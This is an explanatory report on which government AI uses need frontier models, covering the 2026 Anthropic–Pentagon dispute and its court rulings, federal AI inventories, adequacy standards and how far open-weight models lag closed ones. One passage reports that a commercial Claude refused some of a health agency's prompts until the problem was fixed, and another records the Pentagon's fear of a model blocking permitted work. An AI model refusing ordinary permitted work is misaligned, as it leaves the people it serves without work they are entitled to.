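# Which government uses of AI need frontier models

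## What governments use AI for, and why the choice of model matters

Governments use AI to sort documents, translate, match records about the same person across databases, analyse surveillance data, help choose military targets, and attack or defend computer networks. Private companies supply much of the software. When a company refuses to supply its AI for some purpose, the government has to find another supplier, build a system itself or give up that use. The effect of a refusal depends largely on how capable a model the job needs. Some jobs may need a frontier model, one of the few most capable AI models at a given date. For others, an older, smaller or freely downloadable model is good enough.

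In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose, and the US government cut ties with the company.

### The dispute of early 2026

Neither side disputes the outline of events in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always ruled out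 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a legal label that bars a supplier from national security systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation on X a little over an hour later.

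Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, when he signed the determination, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. Some reports date the designation to 5 March, when the Pentagon confirmed the notice to reporters and Bloomberg published *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth also made a second designation under a different statute. The appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) gives 3 March as the date of that one too.

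Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved might one day prove critical to national defence, Amodei wrote, but today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, quote Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, calling the company's limits "reasonable" and large language models "not ready for prime time in national security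 settings".

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in either use, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Pentagon objected instead to a supplier holding "veto power", in Hegseth's phrase, over military decisions. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official argued more practically that the boundaries of both uses were unclear, and that the military could not negotiate case by case or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking something.

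The main question is therefore how much the words "all lawful uses" would permit. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Astral Codex Ten, argues that they permit a lot. On its reading of the law, the government may analyse data it has bought in bulk from companies, apart from certain phone location records. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can rewrite, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. The writers are not specialists in weapons law, though they consulted a national security lawyer. If they are right, Parnell's assurance described current intentions but was not binding.

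### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in two courts, because disputes under the two statutes go to different courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The court found nothing in the record to support this, because Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it running on its own systems. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

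The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second statute. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the danger of judges managing military procurement "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not question Anthropic's motives, which on this view make no difference.

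The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

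### A refusal stops only what others cannot supply

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". The official who spoke to Axios was less sure, conceding that quick replacement would be hard because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. How easily a model can be replaced matters beyond this case, because a company's refusal stops a government only when no other company can supply a good enough model. Otherwise, the government goes ahead with another supplier, perhaps at a different price or on a different date.

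The claim had some support from the start. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* that OpenAI and xAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, had already accepted contracts for all lawful purposes. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind saw that a lone refusal was weak and urged their employers to take the same position as Anthropic. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote. A refusal may hold if every company with a model good enough for the job joins it.

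Some of the government's own conduct, however, suggests that Anthropic's models were hard to replace. It threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which makes little sense for a product with easy substitutes. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was deploying it. This suggests that some agencies wanted Mythos in particular, though it doesn't establish that they needed it.

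The claim also applies differently to Anthropic's two limits. Anthropic objects to surveillance mainly on principle, so a supplier with other principles can step in. It objects to autonomous weapons mainly because the technology is not good enough. If that is correct, a willing supplier with a weaker language model has nothing suitable to offer either, and the government is held back by the state of the technology. Weapons may, however, run on software that is not a language model.

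### Kinds of model

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a vast amount of text and then produces answers, translations, summaries or computer code. With access to other software, it can also act as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. It loses that label when better models overtake it, though it still does every job as well as it did before.

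Most frontier models are closed. The developer keeps the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and customers use the model on the developer's terms. An older closed model is usually cheaper, but its maker can still refuse to sell it. Developers also restrict how their models are used, partly by contract and partly through training. The limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Training can make the model itself refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

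Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. No company can take the model back afterwards, and a government with competent engineers can retrain it to remove behavior it doesn't want, but the government has to find the hardware and staff. A model of any of these kinds is a commodity model for a particular job if it is good enough for that job and easy to get, either from several suppliers or by download. The same model can be a commodity for translation but not good enough for harder jobs.

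Many government AI systems do one narrow task and cannot write text. A face recognition system turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for faces already on file. Number-plate readers and programs that spot vehicles in drone footage are equally narrow. Anthropic's refusal does not affect these systems, since agencies can buy them from other companies and run them without a language model.

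### What US agencies report

US civilian agencies must report how they use AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the latest inventory, for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over the previous year at 69%. Government Executive reports a 105% increase because it starts from a lower count for 2024. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 after a change in what it reported, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

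The Department of Health and Human Services has the most entries, 447, followed by NASA and then Veterans Affairs with 367. Science is the largest category across the government, ahead of administration, IT and law enforcement. Law enforcement accounts for 170 of the Justice Department's 314 entries and for 86 entries at Homeland Security. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of the uses with a known status are still pilots or have not reached deployment.

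Only 445 uses carry the label "high-impact", which applies where AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action. This test leaves many uses unlabeled. Agencies removed 32 uses from the riskier group between 2024 and 2025, including machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, they reasoned that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

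Language models account for a minority of government AI uses, or did at least until recently. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or the like) among 1,110 AI uses at 11 federal agencies in 2024 (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). That is about a quarter, up from 32 of 571 a year earlier. Claude appears 25 times in the 2025 inventory, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services, and versions of Microsoft's Copilot appear 102 times.

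Those 25 mentions understate how far the government relied on Claude. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many off-the-shelf products in bulk instead of listing each use. It also exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where, according to Amodei, Claude was used extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The inventory is therefore good evidence of how the government uses AI in paperwork, hospitals and policing, but it doesn't cover war.

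### Six uses

The six uses considered here range from routine office work to combat. Document sorting means putting a text in the right category or deciding whether a person needs to read it. For instance, one agency within Health and Human Services uses AI to pick out grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes. Translation turns foreign-language text or speech into something an official can read. Record linkage means deciding which entries in separate databases concern the same person, and the surveillance that Amodei described requires it.

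Surveillance analytics means searching camera footage, location data or messages for particular people or patterns of behaviour. Astral Codex Ten points out that cost used to be the main restraint, since no agency could afford to have people read every message sent in a month. A cheap model that reads fairly well might remove that restraint sooner than a more capable but expensive one.

Targeting support helps soldiers find, check and rank possible targets, and with more automation it gradually becomes a weapon that chooses targets itself. The military used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with the software firm Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Axios did not report what Claude did. Cyber operations find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit or repair them. Anthropic did not object to the military using Claude for offensive cyber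 work, and it offered Mythos to government partners for cyber defence.

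## Step one: split the use into tasks and decide what counts as good enough

A surveillance programme is a series of tasks, and each may need a different kind of software. To find the members of a smuggling ring through their phone calls, for example, an agency has to collect the recordings, transcribe them, match voices and numbers to known people, rank the calls by how suspicious they look, investigate the ones at the top, and act, perhaps by arresting someone.

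Collecting the data takes legal authority or a purchase, and a lot of storage, but hardly any AI. Narrow programs can transcribe and match. Ranking takes some understanding of language, which a cheap model may well have. A frontier model is most likely to matter in the investigation, where someone has to follow a lead through hundreds of documents and notice what doesn't fit. Officers make the arrest. An agency that loses its frontier model therefore loses help with one or two of the six tasks, and it can use people or weaker software for those instead.

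Agencies already buy AI task by task. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes the tools that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had listed by January 2026. One sorts incoming tips with commercial language models. Another, called ELITE, extracts addresses from records such as warrants. Others search phones or compare faces and fingerprints with government files. That month ICE also began scoring job applicants' résumés with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier.

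Work that sounds like a single task usually has parts. The British government's Consult tool sorts replies to public consultations by theme in five steps, according to *Consult*, a description by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). The software judges whether each reply agrees with the proposal, generates topics from the replies, merges duplicates, rewords topics that take sides, and assigns replies to the remaining topics. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) recommend giving narrow steps to small models and sending only hard reasoning to a large one. In their example, a farm advice service diagnoses a crop disease with a decision tree, an old technique that needs little computing power, and uses a small language model only to put the answer into conversational Tamil.

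Splitting work between models can be slower and more expensive than using one strong model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a strong model that handed coding jobs to a cheap local one and then checked the results. In one comparison, the strong model cost about 19 cents this way and 13 cents when it did the work alone, and the job took 126 seconds instead of 27. Writing instructions, reviewing and repairing cost more than the cheap model saved. Errors also build up from task to task, so cheap models that do each task fairly well may still run the whole programme badly. If each of six tasks goes right 95% of the time, the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain goes right only about 74% of the time.

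### Building a system and running it

A frontier model can also write software that runs without it. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, had language models write programs that check building designs against regulations, such as the minimum size of a parking space. Experts first set out each rule in plain logic and labelled sample designs. The model then planned, wrote and tested a program in up to 30 rounds. The finished program is ordinary Python code and checks new designs without any language model.

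On ten rules, the programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote scored 98% on average against the experts' verdicts and cost $4.59 each to produce. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 95% at $1.20 per program and was as good on most of the rules. Much of its score came from the scaffold, which is the software, tools and instructions around the model. With simpler scaffolds it scored only 50% to 66%. A smaller open-weight model running on a single desktop machine scored 56% even with the full scaffold.

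*The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (2026) compares the costs of written code and language models. Code costs money to develop and maintain but almost nothing to run, while a model costs money on every decision. If a program costs $5 to write and a model costs a tenth of a cent per decision, the program is cheaper after 5,000 decisions, leaving aside the experts' time. Calling a model every time makes more sense for rare, valuable decisions, such as an approval that could avert a million-dollar loss.

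An agency that has finished building software with a frontier model keeps the code even if the company withdraws the model. It needs a capable model again only when the rules change or the program breaks, and by then a substitute may have caught up. It is therefore worth checking whether a system, such as a workflow that Pentagon staff built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, still uses the frontier model when it runs. Some jobs need a model every time because fixed rules can't read free text well. Even then, a frontier model can write the instructions and test cases for a small model.

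### Where the bar can come from

The adequacy bar is the lowest performance at which the government would go ahead with a use. Ravindran and colleagues advise agencies to state the bar first and then choose the smallest model that clears it. They think developers have seldom done this, and that this is one reason many systems are more powerful than the job requires. The bar can be based on how well people do the job, what the law requires, what an opponent can do, or what the agency will tolerate.

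Human performance is a natural yardstick and fairly easy to measure. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores for Consult. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of right answers the tool found and the share of its answers that were right. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 when compared with human reviewers, who scored 0.74 when compared with each other. *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found the same pattern with 125 people and 87,738 responses, though it comes from the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool.

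Agreement is a weaker standard than accuracy, because reviewers who disagree with each other can't all be right. Some uses, such as reading every message sent in a month, also have no human performance to compare with. The government is then choosing between a mediocre reading and none, which makes a low standard easy to accept.

A legal standard is useful because someone outside the agency can enforce it, but the law usually requires reasonable effort rather than a particular level of accuracy. In a freedom of information case, the Tenth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, repeated the rule that courts judge whether the agency searched adequately, not whether further documents might exist. Civil lawsuits work similarly. In June 2026 a magistrate judge in California held generative AI to the same test of reasonableness and proportionality as older ways of searching documents, according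 to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to run its AI tool over all the files it had agreed to search, without first narrowing them by keyword. The judge refused, noting that the extra work would be disproportionate. An agency could probably meet such a standard with an older model.

The rules for high-impact federal AI are stricter, but they also concern procedure. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff and offer a way to appeal. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists these requirements, and they include no accuracy figure. OMB told agencies to stop any use that did not meet them by 3 April 2026. Homeland Security did not fill in most of its records until July.

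Both standards can be too low when an agency faces an opponent. A fraud filter as good as a trained clerk is of little use once fraudsters have learned to get past clerks. In these cases the agency has to ask what its opponents can do, which is hard to find out and changes over time.

### The government's own bar

A prediction of whether a refusal will stop a government should use the government's own standard for what counts as good enough. That standard can be far lower than an outsider would expect, especially where the officials who choose the model don't bear the consequences of its mistakes.

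In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He wrote the first version with AI's help on his second day, and the tool ran on older OpenAI models. ProPublica obtained the code and found glaring errors, such as valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia acknowledged the flaws and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The department says that staff reviewed every decision.

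The Transportation Department plans to use Google's Gemini to draft safety regulations. "We want good enough," its top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, according to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed. Some staff objected that errors in such rules could lead to injuries and deaths. Travellers would bear most of that risk.

The Department of Homeland Security cut the target accuracy of SAVE, the linked databases it uses to check whether people are citizens, from 99% to 97%, the Washington Times (2026) reported. The target covers checks that staff make by hand, so it doesn't measure the software. Many states now run their voter rolls through SAVE, and voters and county clerks have had to correct many of the mistakes. In data that the Texas Tribune and ProPublica gathered from 97 Texas counties, more than 5% of the people SAVE had identified as noncitizens were citizens. Missouri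 told counties to suspend flagged voters before it had confirmed the results, and St. Louis County's list later shrank from 691 names to 133. Brian Broderick, who heads the division that runs SAVE, said it was up to the states to decide how to use the data.

A system that is "adequate" in this sense may still be inaccurate or unlawful. ICE agents were using the agency's face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, before ICE had finished the required impact assessment. A programme can also run for months while a court decides whether it is legal.

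An agency's tolerance for errors also changes. Lawsuits, hearings and bad press make the agency bear some of the consequences of its errors, and ICE had retired its résumé screener by July 2026, amid scrutiny of its hiring. A military commander whose own troops may die from a targeting error has reason to set a high standard from the start. Officials who insist on the best model but are refused it may find that the second best is acceptable. The systems an agency has already launched are therefore better evidence of its standard than what officials say they need.

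### Saturated and contested tasks

On a saturated task, better models bring little or no gain because existing ones already do it about as well as it can be done. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 collections of test tasks and classes 13 of them as largely saturated, with the best models scoring above 90%. Frontier models have the largest lead over weaker ones on tasks of medium difficulty, because nearly all models succeed at the easiest tasks and fail at the hardest.

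Accuracy on a saturated task can level off well below 100%. Shi and colleagues found that about a third of the hardest tasks they examined were themselves faulty, so a good answer could be marked wrong. Consult's reviewers often disagreed about which topic a reply belonged to, so no model can match all of them. Some of SAVE's errors occurred because Social Security records were out of date for people who had since become citizens, and a better model can't detect a naturalisation that isn't recorded. If accuracy levels off below the government's standard, a frontier model doesn't help, so a refusal makes no difference.

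On a contested task, the standard for good enough rises as opponents improve. After Lavingia published his code, some contractors wrote to ask how to keep their contracts from being cut. Job applicants rework their résumés to suit screening software. Some ICE tools are meant to detect people who deliberately misidentify themselves, so they face opponents from the start. The same task can be saturated in one setting and contested in another. Transcription is routine for a witness interview, but it can be contested when two people suspect that someone is listening and speak in code.

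A contested task doesn't always need a frontier model, because how good the model must be depends on what the opponent has. An older model may be enough against petty fraud but useless against a foreign intelligence service with the latest systems. Delay also matters more on contested tasks, because an opponent can exploit the time an agency spends waiting for a better model. On a saturated task, an agency loses little by getting that model six months late.

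### A million documents

For example, suppose an agency has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. A model flags the ones that look relevant, and staff read everything it flags. An older model finds 90% of the relevant documents and wrongly flags 5% of the irrelevant ones. A frontier model finds 95% and wrongly flags 3%.

| | Older model | Frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant documents found | 9,000 | 9,500 |
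| Relevant documents missed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Irrelevant documents flagged | 49,500 | 29,700 |
| Documents that staff read | 58,500 | 39,200 |
| Reading time at two minutes each | 1,950 hours | 1,307 hours |

The capability margin is how much better the refusing company's model does a job than the best substitute. Here it is 500 documents and about 640 staff hours, or roughly four people working for four weeks. Reading all million documents would take staff more than 33,000 hours. The older model saves 94% of that time and the frontier model saves 96%, so most of the benefit comes from having any decent model.

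At $50 an hour, the extra reading would cost about $32,000, which alone would hardly stop the programme, but a deadline might. Ten people reading 40 hours a week would need nearly five weeks with the older model and a little over three with the frontier model. If a court wants the documents in four weeks, the refusal matters unless the agency can borrow three more readers.

The missed documents matter only if the agency needs to find more than 90% but no more than 95% of the relevant documents. If it needs only 85%, both models are good enough, and if it needs 99%, neither is, so it would have had to find another method anyway. Even when the requirement falls between 90% and 95%, the agency may be able to set the older model to flag more documents. Suppose that the older model then finds 95% of the relevant documents but also flags 12% of the irrelevant ones. Staff would have to read 128,300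 documents, which takes nearly 3,000 hours more than with the frontier model. A refusal is binding when it leaves the government unable to carry out the use adequately by other means, so here it binds only if the agency lacks the people, money or time for the extra reading.

How serious a miss is also depends on what the documents contain. Missing 500 invoices is a nuisance, but missing one warning of an attack could be a disaster. Staff also have to read more documents to find each relevant one when relevant documents are rare. If only 100 of the million documents were relevant, staff would read about 557 documents for each one they found with the older model, and about 317 with the frontier model.

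The example also assumes that somebody reads the documents the model flags. If each document is a person's file and the agency acts on the flags directly, it will wrongly act against 49,500 people with the older model and 29,700 with the frontier model. This difference of 19,800 people is the largest between the two models, but an agency that isn't held accountable for such errors may ignore it.

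### How the sorting goes wrong

When a task is defined too broadly, people tend to judge its difficulty by whichever part comes to mind. Someone who asks whether "intelligence analysis" needs a frontier model may picture an analyst piecing together a plot, answer yes, and conclude that a refusal would stop the whole programme, including the transcription and filing that make up much of the work. Someone who thinks first of the filing may wrongly conclude that none of the work needs a frontier model.

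The Veterans Affairs tool shows how a broad label like "sorting contracts" can make a hard task sound routine. The tool had at least two jobs. One was to find each contract's value, which officials could have looked up in public databases without AI. The other was to decide whether the hospitals could do without the service, which takes knowledge of how the department works. The prompts left out that knowledge, and the models saw only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. Experts blamed some errors on the old models, but a frontier model with the same instructions would still have lacked most of the information it needed.

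An analyst can also mistakenly apply their own standard instead of the government's. Travis County, Texas, called SAVE's error rate "wholly unacceptable" for a system that can cost people their place on the voter roll. Rosemary Jenks, of the Immigration Accountability Project, said of the manual checks' 98% accuracy, "I'm pretty happy with that for a government program." An analyst who shares the county's view may be right about what the government should do, but would be wrong to predict that Homeland Security must wait for better software, since SAVE processed more than 60 million voter queries in about a year. An analyst who thinks 90% is enough can make the opposite mistake, by expecting a refusal to have no effect on a commander who won't go ahead with less than 95%.

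## Step two: measure how far ahead the frontier model is

Once an agency has split a use into tasks and set its adequacy bar, it can measure the capability margin on each task. It lists the substitutes it can get, runs them and the refused model on the same sample of its own work, and compares the results.

### Substitutes, tests and units

The list should include only what the agency could use on the day of the refusal: open-weight models, ordinary software, its own staff, and closed models from other companies that accept its terms. The agency may lack the hardware for some open-weight models. Anyone may download Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but it takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In Mozilla's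 figures from September 2026, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An agency without the hardware can rent a hosted copy of a large model from a cloud company. That company can refuse too, but others can host the same model.

The agency should test the models on many of its own files, with answers that staff have worked out beforehand. In the earlier example of a million documents, an older model found 90% of the relevant ones and a frontier model found 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the agency would need to try each model on about 430 relevant documents. If one document in a hundred is relevant, staff would have to read about 43,000 random documents to find that many, which would take roughly 1,400 hours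 at two minutes each. Running both models on the same documents can reduce the number needed, and the agency can reuse the set whenever a new model comes out.

The agency can express the margin as a score, a cost or a length of time. In the example, the frontier model's score is five percentage points better. To compare costs at the same quality, the agency can estimate the cost of getting the older model to find 95% too. The older model would have to flag more documents, and the extra reading would cost about $150,000 at $50 an hour. To measure the lag in time, the agency also has to run older frontier models on the test. If the first closed model to reach 90% came out eight months before the first open-weight one, the release lag is eight months.

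The score shows whether the substitute meets the required standard, and the cost shows what the agency would spend on staff time to make up the difference. The lag gives a rough estimate of how long the agency would wait for an open-weight model as good as the one it lost. The estimate is rough because it is based on the last catch-up, and the next one could take more or less time.

### Epoch AI's general index

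Outsiders can't see an agency's files, so they rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one education researchers use to compare students who took different exams.

Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model gets 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fits all these numbers at once, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a capability of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has a capability of 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information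 about a model's capability.

Epoch AI calls its index values abstract numbers until someone converts them back into test scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model gets half of each benchmark right, the formula predicts that a model eight points higher gets about 65% on WeirdML and 84% on ARC-AGI. On a much easier benchmark, with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty 20 points below the weaker model, the two would get 98.5% and 99.7%. An eight-point gap can therefore be decisive on one task but make almost no difference on a task where both models already score near 100%.

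Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11 points) between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

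The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and the open-weight model only had to come out ahead in 5% of the recalculations. If its best estimate has to be higher than the frontier model's, the lag is six months. The frontier's pace also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

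### Which substitutes count

The margin depends heavily on which other companies will sell to the government. When the Pentagon's deadline expired on 27 February 2026, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156, differences well within the margin of error. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148. If the Pentagon could buy from Google or OpenAI, it lost nothing in general capability, but if every frontier company had refused, it would have lost about eight points.

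The official who told Axios that other companies were "just behind" was talking about specialised government applications, which the index doesn't measure. The top closed models have stayed close together since then. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166.

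The newest open-weight figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different general index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, so estimates can differ by weeks depending on when they are made.

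The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An agency that won't run a Chinese model therefore faces nearly twice the lag on this measure. Ergo came out only on 1 December, so an agency looking for a substitute in the spring could not have used it.

Mozilla also estimated the gap, but with data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the longest tasks a model can finish with 50% reliability, measured by how long they take people. In data up to 1 September 2026, open-weight models reached a given task length an average of about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

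### Public and private tests

The size of the lead depends a good deal on whether the benchmark's questions are public or kept secret by its makers. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The lag is measured by setting a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counting the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was shortest around then and has grown since.

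Leaked questions probably explain part of the difference. Public questions and their answers can end up in a model's training data, so the model remembers an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also keep adjusting a model until it does well on a known test. Closed companies can do both, but the evidence suggests that open-weight developers do more of it. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the American ones. Lambert still considers their models strong and thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to that focus.

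Several of the private tests also contain strange problems unlike anything in the training data. Lambert names WeirdML and the second version of ARC-AGI as tests on which open-weight models are very far behind. Some of the extra months may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than their secrecy.

Other factors could make the eight-to-ten-month gap on private tests an overestimate. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there lowers the score. OpenAI has had access to questions from one of the private tests, FrontierMath, which may have inflated closed models' scores. The lag on real work could still be longer than on any benchmark, because closed companies have more paying customers and learn from their complaints.

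An agency's own files can also serve as a private test if nobody has published them. If the agency's work is unusual, it should expect a lag closer to the longer one.

### The lag on a single task

Epoch AI also ran a test that resembles a real inspection job. It bought three pieces of IKEA furniture, made deliberate mistakes while assembling them, and took 60 photographs along the way. According to Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA*, Epoch AI sometimes kept building after a mistake so that the error wasn't the last visible step. Each model received a photograph, the official manual, a zoom tool and a way to run code. It had to find the step that had gone wrong, if any, and explain the problem.

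Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score on the test rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% ten months later, and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on the test, was only about 4.4 months behind on the general index, according to the Chinese news site ITHome's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026). Two other popular open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3, couldn't take the test because they don't accept images. An agency that needs a model to work with images would therefore have fewer substitutes than one that only handles text.

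How much a lag matters depends on how fast frontier models are improving. If the best score had risen steadily, it would have gained about five percentage points a month, and a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 points. On a saturated task, the same lag would mean almost no gap in scores.

Epoch AI warned that the test's 60 photographs of three builds make it hard to tell how far the results apply to other physical tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*. GPT-6 Astra's lead of ten percentage points over the runner-up amounts to about six photographs. But the longer lag is not unique to furniture. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026.

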